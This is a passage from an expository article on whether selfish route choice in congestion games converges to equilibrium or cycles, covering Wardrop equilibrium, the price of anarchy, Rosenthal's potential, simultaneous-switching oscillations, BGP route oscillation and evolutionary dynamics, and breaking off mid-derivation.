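# Day-to-day oscillation of route choice in congestion games: when selfish routing settles and when it cycles

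## Congestion games, equilibrium and what it means to settle

In day-to-day route choice, travellers repeatedly choose a road, or a path through a computer network, based on how long earlier trips took. Each wants a short trip but slows down everyone else on the same road. Traffic engineers, economists and computer scientists have studied the outcome since the 1950s, mostly by looking for an equilibrium, a division of traffic at which no traveller gains by changing route. In some models, travellers who adjust their routes from day to day reach equilibrium, but in others that look almost the same, they keep switching between roads forever.

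### Congestion games

The standard model is the congestion game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. Each player, such as a driver, chooses a set of resources, such as the stretches of road that make up a route. Each resource e has a cost function c_e, where c_e(x_e) is the cost to each user when x_e players use the resource. This cost never falls as x_e rises. A player's total cost is the sum of c_e(x_e) over the resources she chooses, so it depends on how many other players use those resources but not on who they are.

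An atomic congestion game has a finite number of players, each of whom makes up a noticeable share of the traffic. If 100 drivers share two roads, one driver who switches roads moves one per cent of the traffic. A non-atomic game has a continuum of players, each too small to affect travel times alone, so traffic behaves like a fluid and we only need to track the share on each route. The non-atomic model is closer to rush-hour traffic and is usually easier to analyse.

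A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can lower her own cost by changing only her own choice. Its non-atomic form is the Wardrop equilibrium, in which every route in use takes the same time and no unused route is faster. Wardrop stated this condition in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), which addressed the problem of forecasting where traffic would go after a road improvement. Planners usually guessed the speeds on the new roads and then assigned every vehicle to the quickest route. But speed depends on flow, so the rerouted vehicles changed the speeds used to route them. Wardrop proposed two criteria that avoid this circularity. The first is the equal-times condition, and the second is that the average journey time is as low as possible. A planner would want the second, but drivers acting for themselves do not generally produce it.

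### Two roads

The smallest useful example has a fixed number of drivers who travel every day between the same two points over either of two identical roads. A road takes 10 minutes when empty and 20 minutes more when everyone is on it, so its travel time is 10 + 20 × (share of drivers on it). Write x for the share on road 1. The time on road 1 minus the time on road 2 is then

(10 + 20x) − (10 + 20(1 − x)) = 40(x − ½) minutes.

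The two roads' travel times are equal only at x = ½, so the only Wardrop equilibrium of this example network is a 50/50 split, where both roads take 20 minutes. At 60/40, the crowded road takes 22 minutes and the other takes 18.

The average trip takes 20 + 40(x − ½)² minutes. This average is lowest at the equilibrium, so on this network no planner could give selfish drivers a shorter average trip once they reach it. The average is highest, at 30 minutes, when all drivers take the same road.

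With 100 separate drivers in place of a fluid, 50/50 is still an equilibrium, since a driver who switched alone would be one of 51 on the other road and take 20.2 minutes. The atomic game also has an equilibrium in which every driver tosses a coin each morning to choose a road. No driver can do better than the coin if all the others are tossing one, and the average trip takes 20.1 minutes. The probabilities stay fixed in this equilibrium, but the actual split varies around 50/50 from day to day, even though no driver is reacting to anything.

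### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total travel time that any assignment of drivers to routes can achieve. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that it is at most 4/3 in non-atomic games with linear travel times, meaning a fixed part plus a part proportional to traffic.

A network that Dietrich Braess discovered reaches the bound. Drivers go from s to t through either v or w. The route through v starts with a congestible leg that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it, and ends with a leg that always takes 1 hour. The route through w has the constant leg first and the congestible leg last. Half the drivers take each route, and everyone needs 1½ hours. Adding a link from v to w that takes no time creates the route s–v–w–t, which uses only the two congestible legs,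 so every driver takes it and needs 2 hours. The best assignment is still the old one at 1½ hours, so the ratio is exactly 4/3. The old assignment is no longer an equilibrium, because a single driver could switch to the new link and arrive in about an hour.

Roughgarden and Tardos showed that if travel time may rise with traffic in any continuous way, the ratio has no upper limit, although the total travel time of selfish drivers never exceeds that of an optimal assignment of twice as many drivers. In atomic games with linear costs the bound is 5/2. The gap between 5/2 and 4/3 is partly due to small numbers of players. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) works through a game with two players and two roads, where each road's cost equals the number of players on it. If both players choose by tossing a coin, their average cost is 3/2, compared with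 1 if they take different roads. With N players (N even) the ratio is 1 + 1/N, which is nearly 1 for a city's worth of drivers.

### Getting there

All of these results are about equilibria. A division of traffic is an equilibrium if no driver could do better by switching routes while the others keep theirs. The definition does not specify how drivers choose routes the next day if the division is not an equilibrium.

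In the founding texts, convergence to equilibrium is an assumption. Wardrop thought the equal-times criterion likely in practice because one might assume that "traffic will tend to settle down into an equilibrium situation". He gave no argument for this, though it was a reasonable assumption for an engineer. Roughgarden and Tardos treat equilibrium as a steady state and suggest that daily rush-hour commuters come closest to it. By 2010 researchers were studying the assumption directly. In *Routing Without Regret*, Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) remark that work on the price of anarchy "implicitly assumes" that selfish behaviour ends in equilibrium, and then ask when it does.

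We still need a revision rule, which specifies how a driver's next choice depends on the travel times she has observed. If the split in the example network is 60/40 one day, road 1 is four minutes slower, so its drivers have a reason to switch. If one in six of them switches, the next day's split is exactly 50/50. If all of them switch, everyone is on road 2 the next day, the trip takes 30 minutes, and everyone has a reason to switch back. In both cases the drivers are selfish and respond to the same correct information, and the equilibrium is the same.

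A congestion game can fail to settle even when it has an equilibrium. Rosenthal proved that every atomic congestion game has an equilibrium in which each player picks a single route. His proof uses a potential, a single function of the traffic split that falls whenever a driver moves to a faster route. Non-atomic games have an equilibrium whenever travel times are continuous and never fall as traffic increases. Some routing systems lack this guarantee, and they can oscillate for reasons unrelated to congestion.

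The best-known case is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), through which the separately run networks of the internet exchange routes. BGP lets each network's operator rank paths by its own policy, which may put a longer path above a shorter one. Engineers widely believed that such protocols always converge until Varadhan, Govindan and Estrin (1996), in *Persistent Route Oscillations in Inter-Domain Routing*, showed that some combinations of policies make routes oscillate persistently. In a simple example, three networks form a ring around one destination. Each operator prefers sending traffic through the next network in the ring to sending it directly, but only while that next network sends its own traffic directly. No assignment of paths satisfies all three operators, so at least one always has a reason to change. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain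 Routing*, call such a circle of preferences a dispute wheel. They proved that if there is no dispute wheel, there is a single stable solution and a simplified version of the protocol finds it. If there is one, there may be no stable solution, or the protocol may fail to find one that exists. They noted that nobody knew whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability that engineers had observed on the internet.

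Travel time plays no part in the ring. The three operators would keep changing paths even if the links were empty, and slowing them down or giving them better measurements of delay would not produce a stable solution. The example network, by contrast, always has a stable solution, and whether traffic settles there depends on how drivers change routes.

### Four meanings of "settle"

A claim that traffic settles can mean at least four things, and the theorems in this field are about different ones.

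In the most literal sense, settling means that the daily split converges, so x approaches ½ and stays near it. It can also mean that the average share on road 1 tends to ½ over many days, whether or not the share is close to ½ on any particular day.

Blum and colleagues define a driver's regret per day as her average travel time so far minus the average she would have had by taking the best single route every day, with traffic unchanged. Traffic settles in this sense if average regret shrinks to zero, so that in the long run no fixed route would have been faster on average. A planner may instead ask only whether total travel time is near its lowest possible value.

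On the example network one can compute all four for any pattern of traffic. Regret is in minutes per trip, averaged over drivers.

| Pattern | Daily split | Average share on road 1 | Regret | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 every day | at equilibrium | 50% | 0 | 20 min |
| 55/45 and 45/55 on alternate days | never converges | 50% | 0.1 | 20.1 min |
| 90/10 and 10/90 on alternate days | never converges | 50% | 6.4 | 26.4 min |
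| 90/10 every day | constant, but not at equilibrium | 90% | 14.4 | 26.4 min |

In the third pattern, a driver who always took the same road would spend 28 minutes one day and 12 the next, an average of 20. The typical driver averages 26.4 minutes because they are usually on whichever road is crowded that day. Someone who saw only the monthly average of the split would conclude that traffic was in perfect equilibrium.

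Chotibut and colleagues study two roads whose travel times are proportional to traffic. A continuum of drivers all use multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule that multiplies the probability of each route by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the route's latest travel time. The paper proves that from any starting split with some traffic on both roads, the long-run average split converges exactly to the equilibrium, but the daily split may not. If the roads are identical and demand is large enough, almost every starting split leads to a cycle that repeats every two days, however weakly drivers react, and average regret stays above zero. As demand grows, the cycle comes close to putting everyone on the same road each day. Average travel time then approaches the worst possible value, which is twice the best, even though the equilibrium itself is optimal (the price of anarchy is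 exactly 1). If the roads differ, high demand leads to chaos instead.

So the price of anarchy can be correct about equilibria and still forecast travel times poorly. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) find that this mismatch grows with the steepness of the cost functions. If travel time on identical roads rises like the p-th power of traffic, some common learning rules lead to average costs 2^p times the optimum, while the price of anarchy grows only about as fast as p/ln p. They also object that the classical convergence proofs scale down drivers' reactions by the greatest possible congestion, which means that drivers in a large network would hardly respond to delays. The proofs are still valid, and the objection is to their assumption about how people behave.

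Vanishing regret is a much stronger property than a correct long-run average. Blum and colleagues proved that if every driver's regret goes to zero in a non-atomic game whose travel times do not rise too steeply, then on most days most drivers take a route nearly as fast as the best one available. This holds whatever rules the drivers use, even if they use different ones. In the example network, the average trip over many days takes 20 + 40 × (the average of (x − ½)²) minutes, and the better of the two roads, taken every day, would have averaged 20 minutes or less. Regret is therefore at least 40 × (the average of (x − ½)²), so if regret is small, large deviations from an even split must be rare. With an average regret of 0.01 minutes, the split can be 60/40 or worse on at most one day in forty.

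The result can't be strengthened from "most days" to "every day", because a driver with vanishing regret may still try a bad route now and then, and one who sees only her own travel times has to do so to learn about the others. Vanishing regret also doesn't guarantee low total travel time on every network. In Braess's network with the free link, all drivers spend 2 hours on the new route and have no regret, although a planner could get everyone there in 1½ hours. The result is compatible with the two-day cycle, because drivers who always react with the same strength, as in the model of Chotibut and colleagues, may never lose their regret.

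The last row of the table, a constant split far from equilibrium in which nine drivers in ten could save 16 minutes by switching but don't, has occurred in an experiment with AI agents. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put 50 copies of a GPT model on two identical roads, each taking 20 + 80 × (share of agents on it) minutes, so that an even split gives 60 minutes. Agents who knew only their own recent trips changed roads almost every round, nearly in lockstep, and averaged 96 minutes. Other groups received a daily message that named the less crowded road and warned that many drivers were expected to switch to it. About 96% of those agents stayed on the more crowded road, and the average trip took 95 minutes. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road needed 95.2 minutes and would have needed only 26.4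 if it had switched alone. None of the ten warned groups left this state in 100 rounds. They lost almost as much time as the groups that oscillated, so a steady split is not by itself evidence that drivers have found an equilibrium.

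## One driver at a time, and all at once

In the simplest revision rule, drivers move one at a time. Each driver works out how long every route would take her if nobody else moved, and switches to a faster one if there is one. Game theorists call such a sequence of moves Nash dynamics. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar represent it as a graph in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (2004). Each point is a complete assignment of drivers to routes, and an arrow runs from one assignment to another if a single driver can save time by making that change. An assignment with no outgoing arrow is a pure equilibrium, in which every driver picks one route rather than choosing at random. If the arrows never form a loop, every sequence of moves must end at a pure equilibrium, because there are only finitely many assignments.

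### Why taking turns works

In a congestion game with finitely many drivers the arrows never form a loop. Rosenthal's proof is short enough to give in full. Imagine that all the roads start empty and the drivers arrive one after another, each paying the travel time she finds on joining. The first driver on road e pays c_e(1), the second pays c_e(2), and so on. If x_e drivers end up on road e, all the payments together come to

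Φ = Σ_e [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(x_e)].

This sum is Rosenthal's potential, Φ. It depends only on how many drivers each road ends up with, so the order of arrival doesn't matter and we can treat any driver as the last. Her contribution to the sum is then her actual travel time, since everyone else is already on the road. If she switches routes, the other contributions stay the same, so Φ changes by exactly as much as her travel time does.

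Every improving move therefore lowers Φ, so no assignment can come up twice. The sequence has to stop, and it can only stop where no driver can gain by switching. This holds no matter who moves next, or whether she takes the fastest route or just a faster one. Monderer and Shapley, who worked out the general theory of such functions in the 1990s, called this the finite improvement property. They also proved a converse, that apart from trivial variations, congestion games are the only games with a function that matches every mover's gain exactly. Fabrikant and colleagues call this result "devastating" for anyone hoping to extend the method. Other games may still have a function that falls whenever someone gains, though not necessarily by the same amount, and that is enough to rule out loops.

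Suppose ten drivers choose between two roads, and the travel time on each road equals the number of drivers on it. Eight start on road 1 and two on road 2.

| Split | Potential | Time on road 1 | Time for one driver who switches | Sum of all travel times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/2 | 36 + 3 = 39 | 8 | 3 | 68 |
| 7/3 | 28 + 6 = 34 | 7 | 4 | 58 |
| 6/4 | 21 + 10 = 31 | 6 | 5 | 52 |
| 5/5 | 15 + 15 = 30 | 5 | 6 | 50 |

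The three drivers who switch save 5, 3 and 1 minutes, and each switch lowers the potential by the same amount. With five drivers on each route, switching would add a minute to a driver's trip, so no one else switches.

In this example the total travel time falls too, but that depends on the network. Suppose road 1 always takes 10 minutes, while road 2 still takes as many minutes as it has drivers. At 5/5 the ten drivers spend a total of 75 minutes. A driver who leaves road 1 cuts her own time from 10 minutes to 6, so the potential falls by 4, but the total rises to 76. Three more drivers follow her, each lowering the potential, and play stops at 1/9 with the total up to 91 minutes.

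### Everyone at once

Drivers take turns only if someone organises it, or if they reconsider at random moments, so that two of them rarely do so together. Commuters who all decide overnight are in effect choosing at the same time.

If the split starts again at 8/2 but all the drivers respond at once, each of the eight on road 1 expects to cut her time from 8 minutes to 3, so all eight switch. The two on road 2 stay. The next day the split is 0/10 and every trip takes 10 minutes. Each driver now expects to have road 1 to herself and finish in 1 minute, so all ten switch. The split then alternates between 10/0 and 0/10 forever, and every trip takes 10 minutes, though it would take 5 if the drivers split evenly.

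The potential rises from 39 to 55 on the first day, when eight drivers leave road 1 at once. This rise can be calculated by treating their switches as if they happened one after another. The first driver to leave saves 5 minutes. Each later driver saves 2 minutes less than the one before, because the road she leaves has one driver fewer and the road she joins has one more. The eight savings are 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5, −7 and −9, which add up to −16, so the potential rises by 16. Switching simultaneously raises the potential only if seven or eight drivers switch. Six would produce 2/8, the mirror image of the starting point, and leave the potential unchanged. Any smaller number would lower it, and three would lead straight to 5/5.

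Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues (2008), in *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games*, generalize this calculation to an inequality. The change in potential is at most the sum of the changes each mover would cause by moving alone, plus an error term for each road that grows with the number of drivers who join or leave it. At 8/2, the individual savings add up to 40 minutes and the error terms to 56. A rule for simultaneous moves has to keep the error terms smaller than the savings.

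### Tossing a coin first

One way to do that is to let each driver on the crowded road switch only with some probability. If each of the eight moves with probability 3/8, three move on average, and the expected split is 5/5. Exactly three drivers move about 28% of the time, and in 73% of cases the two roads end up with between four and six drivers each. The potential falls from 39 to about 31.9 on average. It rises only if seven or eight drivers move, which has a probability of about 0.6%.

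Even-Dar and Mansour (2005), in *Fast Convergence of Selfish Rerouting*, analyse this rule, which they call BALANCE, for n identical drivers on m parallel roads. A driver on a road with more than the average load L̄ stays with probability L̄ divided by the road's load. Otherwise she moves to one of the emptier roads, favouring those with more room. They prove that the drivers reach a pure equilibrium in an expected O(log log n + log m) rounds.

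The log log term arises because the gap between the two roads shrinks to roughly its square root each day. If the gap is d drivers, the rule moves d/2 of them on average, but chance makes the actual number differ from that by something like the square root of d. With a million drivers all starting on one road, the gap typically goes from 1,000,000 to about 1,000, then to about 45, then to about 9. Drivers switching one at a time would need about 500,000 moves to narrow the gap that much.

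A selfish driver may not follow this rule. At 8/2, suppose the other seven drivers on road 1 each move with probability 3/8. The eighth expects a trip of 5.375 minutes if she stays and 5.625 if she moves, so she would rather stay. Even-Dar and Mansour prove that on two identical roads, a driver never gains more by breaking the rule than the delay one extra driver adds. They also give a second rule that removes this incentive. In this example, it has each driver on road 1 move with a slightly lower probability, 5/14, so that staying and moving both take 5.5 minutes on average. No driver can gain that day by breaking the second rule, and the bound on the number of rounds has the same form.

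Both rules require drivers to know a lot, including whether their own road carries more than the average. The rule in *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing* (Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues, 2006) requires less. Each driver checks one randomly chosen road, and if it is less crowded than hers, she moves there with probability 1 − (its load ÷ her road's load). If two roads carry 8 and 2 drivers, a driver on the busier road checks the other one half the time and then moves with probability 3/4, so her overall chance of moving is again 3/8. Whatever today's split is, the expected load on every road tomorrow is exactly the average.

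If drivers instead moved whenever the road they looked at was less crowded, half of those on the more crowded road would switch every day. The split would keep swinging between about two thirds and one third, for example from 40/20 to 20/40 and back. *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing with Weights and Speeds*, a 2011 follow-up for drivers who can see only neighbouring roads, also warns against moving too readily.

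Berenbrink and colleagues prove that, in a slightly modified version, n drivers on m roads reach a pure equilibrium within an expected O(log log n + m⁴) rounds. The modification bans a move to a road with just one driver fewer, which leaves the mover no better off if she moves alone. Without the ban, the expected time can be exponential in the number of roads, because the last small imbalances keep shifting from road to road. The loads get close to balance quickly with or without the ban. If there are many more drivers than roads (m at most the cube root of n), all loads are within any chosen percentage of each other after O(log log n) rounds.

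These results are for parallel roads, but Ackermann and colleagues cover whole networks with a rule based on imitation. Each driver picks another driver at random and calculates how much time she would save by taking that driver's route if nobody else moved. If the saving is large enough, she switches with a probability proportional to the fraction of her current travel time she would save, divided by d. The number d is an upper bound on the elasticity of the travel times, which is the percentage by which a road's travel time grows when its traffic grows by one per cent. For example, a travel time of x², where x is the traffic, has elasticity 2. Without the division by d, drivers moving onto a road with travel time x^d would overshoot the balance by a factor of about d.

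With this damping, the expected potential falls every round until imitation can bring no further gain. Reaching that point can take very long, because the last driver who could benefit from switching may gain little and so switch rarely. Approximate stability, in which all but a small fraction of drivers have travel times close to the average, comes much sooner. If the longest possible travel time stays fixed, the expected time to reach it grows only with the logarithm of the number of drivers.

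Imitation has two drawbacks. First, the probability of copying in the proof also contains a constant that must be smaller than about 1/6,000. In the ten-driver example at 8/2, this gives an average of one move in roughly 6,000 days. The proof does not show that so much caution is necessary, but it is open to Piliouras and colleagues' objection that people do not react this weakly. Second, imitators can't discover a road that nobody uses. If all ten drivers are on road 1, they will stay there and spend 10 minutes each, even though the other road is empty. Ackermann and colleagues fix this by letting drivers occasionally try a route without copying anyone, which guarantees an equilibrium in the long run.

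### How long taking turns can last

The potential argument shows that one-at-a-time play ends, but not how soon. On parallel roads, with n drivers and m roads, play ends within n²m moves, however large the travel times are. Each road has one travel time for each possible number of drivers, so at most n × m different times can occur. We can sort these times and replace each one by its position in the list. A driver who switches to a faster road still moves to a lower position, so a potential built from positions drops by at least 1 with each move. This potential is never larger than n²m, so there can be at most that many moves.

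The trick fails for routes that consist of several roads, because positions do not add up the way minutes do. It still works when each player's options form a matroid, where a player can get from any option to a better one by exchanging one resource at a time, with each exchange an improvement. *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) proves that the number of best-response moves is then at most polynomial in the size of the game. Choosing any three servers out of ten has this structure, but choosing a path through a city generally doesn't, because swapping one street for another breaks the path.

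Without such structure, play can take extremely long. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in general. PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems where the goal is a solution that no small change can improve, and where each single improvement is easy to find. A fast method for a PLS-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, but none is known.

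Their basic construction turns a logic puzzle into a congestion game. Each player sets one variable to true or false, and certain groups of three variables carry a penalty if all three have the same value. Each group has two roads, one for "true" and one for "false", and a player uses the road matching her value in every group she belongs to. If all three players in a group are on the same road, each incurs the group's penalty; otherwise none does. An equilibrium is therefore an assignment of values that no single flip can improve. Some of these games have starting points from which every sequence of improving moves takes exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium. This result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about computation.

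If all drivers share one origin and one destination, a planner can compute an equilibrium quickly. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road with n parallel lanes that hold one driver each, where the k-th lane has delay c_e(k). Sending n drivers through this network with the lowest total delay gives the lowest possible potential, which makes it an equilibrium, and standard methods find it in polynomial time. But drivers who take turns changing routes can take much longer to reach an equilibrium. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking constructed networks with one shared origin and destination in which exactly one driver can improve at every step, so the only possible sequence of moves is exponentially long.

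The slow examples may matter little for real traffic because they are artificial, with travel times chosen to make the game work like a computer. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) cites a result by Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos that small random changes to the costs make exact equilibria easy to find on average, though only for a restricted class of games. Real drivers also don't change their habits to save two seconds, so an approximate equilibrium may be all we can reasonably expect.

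Chien and Sinclair (2007), in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, let a driver move only if she saves more than a fraction ε of her travel time. They assume that all drivers have the same options and that one more driver never multiplies a road's travel time by more than α. If the driver with the largest relative saving always moves next, play among n drivers ends after at most about (nα/ε) × ln(nC) moves, where C is the longest possible travel time. The bound holds because each move removes at least a share ε/(αn) of the potential. The mover saves more than a fraction ε of her travel time, and no other driver's travel time can be much larger than hers, because that driver has the same options and would have moved first.

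In the ten-driver example with ε = 0.1 and α = 2, the bound is about 920 moves, but three are enough. The bound also holds for almost any order of moves, provided every driver gets a chance to move within some fixed interval, although it then grows with the length of that interval.

The assumption that all drivers have the same options is essential. Skopalik and Vöcking (2008) prove in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* that without it, even approximate equilibria are PLS-complete to find, for any reasonable degree of approximation. Some games need exponentially many moves to reach an approximate equilibrium, even if travel times never jump by more than a fixed factor. Their 2007 talk slides sketch the construction, in which some players act as a countdown clock that triggers other players' moves as it runs.

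For travel times that are linear in traffic, Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, compute a short sequence of best responses to a state in which no driver can cut her time by a factor of more than 2 + ε. This is a weak kind of settling, since a driver may still be able to halve her commute. The drivers would also have to move in the order that the algorithm prescribes. According to *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024), it was still an open question how long uncoordinated moves take if every route has only a few roads.

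### When the potential is lost

So far, every driver has added equally to congestion and has had the same travel time as everyone else on her road. Rosenthal's argument requires both conditions. Without them, drivers can repeat the same cycle of route choices even if they switch routes one at a time.

*Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) lets each driver have her own cost for each road, which still rises with the number of users. One driver may hate tolls, and another's car may struggle on hills. With two roads, drivers still always stop switching eventually. If they didn't, their moves would form a loop, and at some moment in it road 2 would be fullest. The driver who has just moved there prefers it even then. At every other moment road 2 is no fuller and road 1 no emptier, so she never has a reason to go back, as she would have to for the loop to close.

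With three roads and three drivers, route choices can cycle. Milchtaich states the conditions for this as inequalities, and the following travel times in minutes satisfy them. The first number is for a driver alone on the road, and the second is for each driver when two share it. If all three drivers take the same road, each takes 50 minutes.

| Driver | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
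| A | 50 / 50 | 20 / 30 | 10 / 40 |
| B | 10 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 20 / 30 |
| C | 20 / 30 | 10 / 40 | 50 / 50 |

Start with A on road 2 and with B and C on road 1. Each driver who moves takes her best available road.

| Roads of A, B, C | Who moves | Switch | Her cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | A | 2 → 3 | 20 → 10 |
| 3, 1, 1 | B | 1 → 3 | 40 → 30 |
| 3, 3, 1 | C | 1 → 2 | 20 → 10 |
| 3, 3, 2 | A | 3 → 2 | 40 → 30 |
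| 2, 3, 2 | B | 3 → 1 | 20 → 10 |
| 2, 1, 2 | C | 2 → 1 | 40 → 30 |

After the sixth move, every driver is back on their original route. Each move saved the driver who made it 10 minutes, but no function of the assignment can fall at every step and still return to its starting value, so the game has no potential of any kind.

The game has two equilibria. If A takes road 3, B road 1 and C road 2, each driver's trip takes 10 minutes. If A takes road 2, B road 3 and C road 1, each trip takes 20 minutes, and nobody can gain by moving alone. The loop also depends on a particular order of moves. At each of its six steps, a second driver would also like to switch, and if she goes first, play reaches an equilibrium at once. In the second row, for example, C could move to road 2 before B moves to road 3, and then everyone would have her favourite road. If a fair coin decides who goes first at each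 step, the chance of completing one lap is 1 in 64.

Milchtaich proves that in such games, from any assignment of n drivers to r roads, some sequence of at most r × n(n+1)/2 best responses leads to a pure equilibrium. So if the next driver to move is chosen at random, play reaches an equilibrium with probability one.

Drivers of different sizes are a harder case. Suppose that a lorry counts as two cars, and that a lorry and a car join an empty road whose travel time is the square of the load. We add up the travel time each has on joining, counting the lorry's twice. If the car comes first, the total is 1 + 2 × 9 = 19. If the lorry comes first, it is 2 × 4 + 9 = 17. The order now matters, so we can no longer treat any driver we choose as the last to arrive. If the travel time equals the load, both orders give 7 and the argument still works, which is why lorries don't break it on the example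 network, where travel times are linear.

With steeper travel times there may be no pure equilibrium. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2020) proves that in some games whose travel times are polynomials of degree d, every assignment leaves at least one driver able to cut her cost by a factor that grows roughly like √d. It was already known that some assignment always keeps this factor down to d. Whether a pure equilibrium exists also depends on the shape of the network. On parallel roads, drivers with different weights but the same travel times always have one, as *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths* (2008) recounts, but on some other simple networks they do not always have one.

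Even without a pure equilibrium, one-at-a-time play ends up in a set of assignments that improving moves can never leave, and within which they can lead from any assignment to any other. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta introduced the term sink equilibrium for such a set. Every finite game has at least one, and a pure equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with a single member. Milchtaich's six-step loop is not a sink equilibrium, because at every step some improving move leads out of the loop.

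The ring of three internet operators, each of whom wants to route through the next one only while that one sends its traffic directly, does have a larger sink. Each operator sends either directly or through its neighbour, which makes eight combinations. Six of them form a loop in which exactly one operator wants to change at any time, and its change leads to the next combination. The other two, in which all three operators do the same thing, lead into the loop after one move. A random order of moves does not help, because in the loop there is never a second operator who wants to move.

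## Gradual adjustment in large populations

On most days a driver takes her usual road without thinking about it, but occasionally something prompts her to compare it with another. If there are many drivers and they reconsider at random times, rather than in turn or all on the same morning, a small share of them is always switching roads and the split of traffic changes smoothly. Game theorists call models of this kind evolutionary dynamics because the best known of them first appeared in biology.

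### From one driver's rule to an equation

In *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015), every driver has an alarm clock that rings at random, on average R times a day, independently of the other drivers' clocks. When the clock of a driver on route i rings, she switches to each other route j with probability ρ_ij / R and otherwise stays on route i. The revision rule sets the switch rates ρ_ij, usually from the current travel times.

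Suppose there are N drivers and a share x_i of them use route i. In a short time dt, about N x_i R dt clocks ring on route i, and about N x_i ρ_ij dt of those rings lead to a switch to route j. The share on route i grows by the arrivals from all other routes and shrinks by the departures. If we divide by N and write ẋ_i for the speed at which the share changes, we get

ẋ_i = Σ_j x_j ρ_ji − x_i Σ_j ρ_ij.

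The ringing rate R has cancelled out. The equation gives only the expected change, but in a large population many drivers revise within a short time under almost the same conditions, so the chance deviations average out. Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that, over any fixed period, the probability that the actual split stays within any chosen margin of the equation's solution approaches 1 as N grows. The period has to be fixed in advance because, if drivers always have some chance of switching, a finite population will eventually pass through every possible split, including everyone on the same road.

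### Four revision rules

The simplest way to fill in the switch rates is by imitation, much as in the rule of Ackermann and colleagues. A driver whose clock rings compares her travel time with that of a randomly chosen driver and copies a faster route with a probability proportional to the time she would save. With c_i for the travel time on route i, and [a]₊ for a if a is positive and zero otherwise, the switch rate is ρ_ij = k x_j [c_i − c_j]₊. The factor x_j is there because she meets drivers of route j in proportion to their number, and k sets how strongly drivers respond to a saving of one minute. Substituting this in the equation gives

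ẋ_i = k x_i Σ_j x_j (c_j − c_i) = k x_i (c̄ − c_i),

where c̄ is the average travel time over all drivers. This is the replicator dynamic, which biologists use for the spread of genetic types. Each route in use grows or shrinks at a percentage rate proportional to its advantage over the average. Multiplicative weights is the version in which everyone updates once a day.

Michael Smith proposed a different rule for highway traffic in 1984. Drivers pick a candidate route from the list of all routes instead of copying another driver, so the switching rate loses the factor x_j and becomes ρ_ij = k [c_i − c_j]₊. In *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) interpret this rule as a model of inertia, since drivers leave a slow route only gradually. Under the best-response dynamic, a driver who reconsiders always takes the fastest route, however little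 time it saves. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamic, drivers switch to routes that are faster than the population's average, at a rate proportional to the difference.

The table compares the four on the example network, where each road takes 10 + 20 × (its share of drivers) minutes. For three of them, k is 1% per day per minute. Best-response drivers reconsider every ten days on average (r = 10% per day). The last two columns show how fast traffic moves from road 1 to road 2, in percentage points per day.

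| Dynamic | Formula for ẋ_i | At 60/40 | At 100/0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | k x_i (c̄ − c_i) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Smith | k (Σ_j x_j [c_j − c_i]₊ − x_i Σ_j [c_i − c_j]₊) | 2.4 | 20 |
| BNN | k ([c̄ − c_i]₊ − x_i Σ_j [c̄ − c_j]₊) | 1.4 | 20 |
| Best response | r (1 − x_i) on the fastest route, −r x_i on the others | 6.0 | 10 |

The zero in the first row is the familiar weakness of imitation, which never discovers an empty road.

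The rules also differ in how much a driver has to know. Imitators and Smith's drivers need two travel times, their own and one other. Best-response drivers need to know exactly which route is fastest, and a tiny change in travel times can redirect all of them. BNN drivers need the average travel time of the whole population, which Sandholm thinks they could hardly find out unless a planner told them. Smith's rule therefore seems the most believable description of drivers. Under this rule, the example network takes about eleven days to go from a 60/40 split to 51/49.

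### The potential falls

All four dynamics lead to the same place on the example network, and a single function explains why. Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten introduced it in 1956, well before Rosenthal's version for finitely many drivers. With a continuum of drivers, Rosenthal's sum becomes an integral,

Φ(x) = Σ_e ∫₀^{u_e} c_e(z) dz,

where u_e is the share of traffic on road e. Each of the example network's roads contributes 10 times its share plus 10 times the square of its share, so

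Φ(x) = 10 + 10(x² + (1 − x)²).

Its value is 20 when everyone is on one road, 15.2 at 60/40 and 15 at 50/50, the lowest point.

To see how Φ changes as drivers move, add a small share of traffic dx to a route. Each road on the route receives dx more traffic, so its integral grows by dx times its current travel time. Altogether Φ rises by dx times the travel time of the route. Removing traffic from a route lowers Φ in the same way. If drivers move from route i to route j at speed f_ij, then Φ changes at speed

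dΦ/dt = −Σ f_ij (c_i − c_j),

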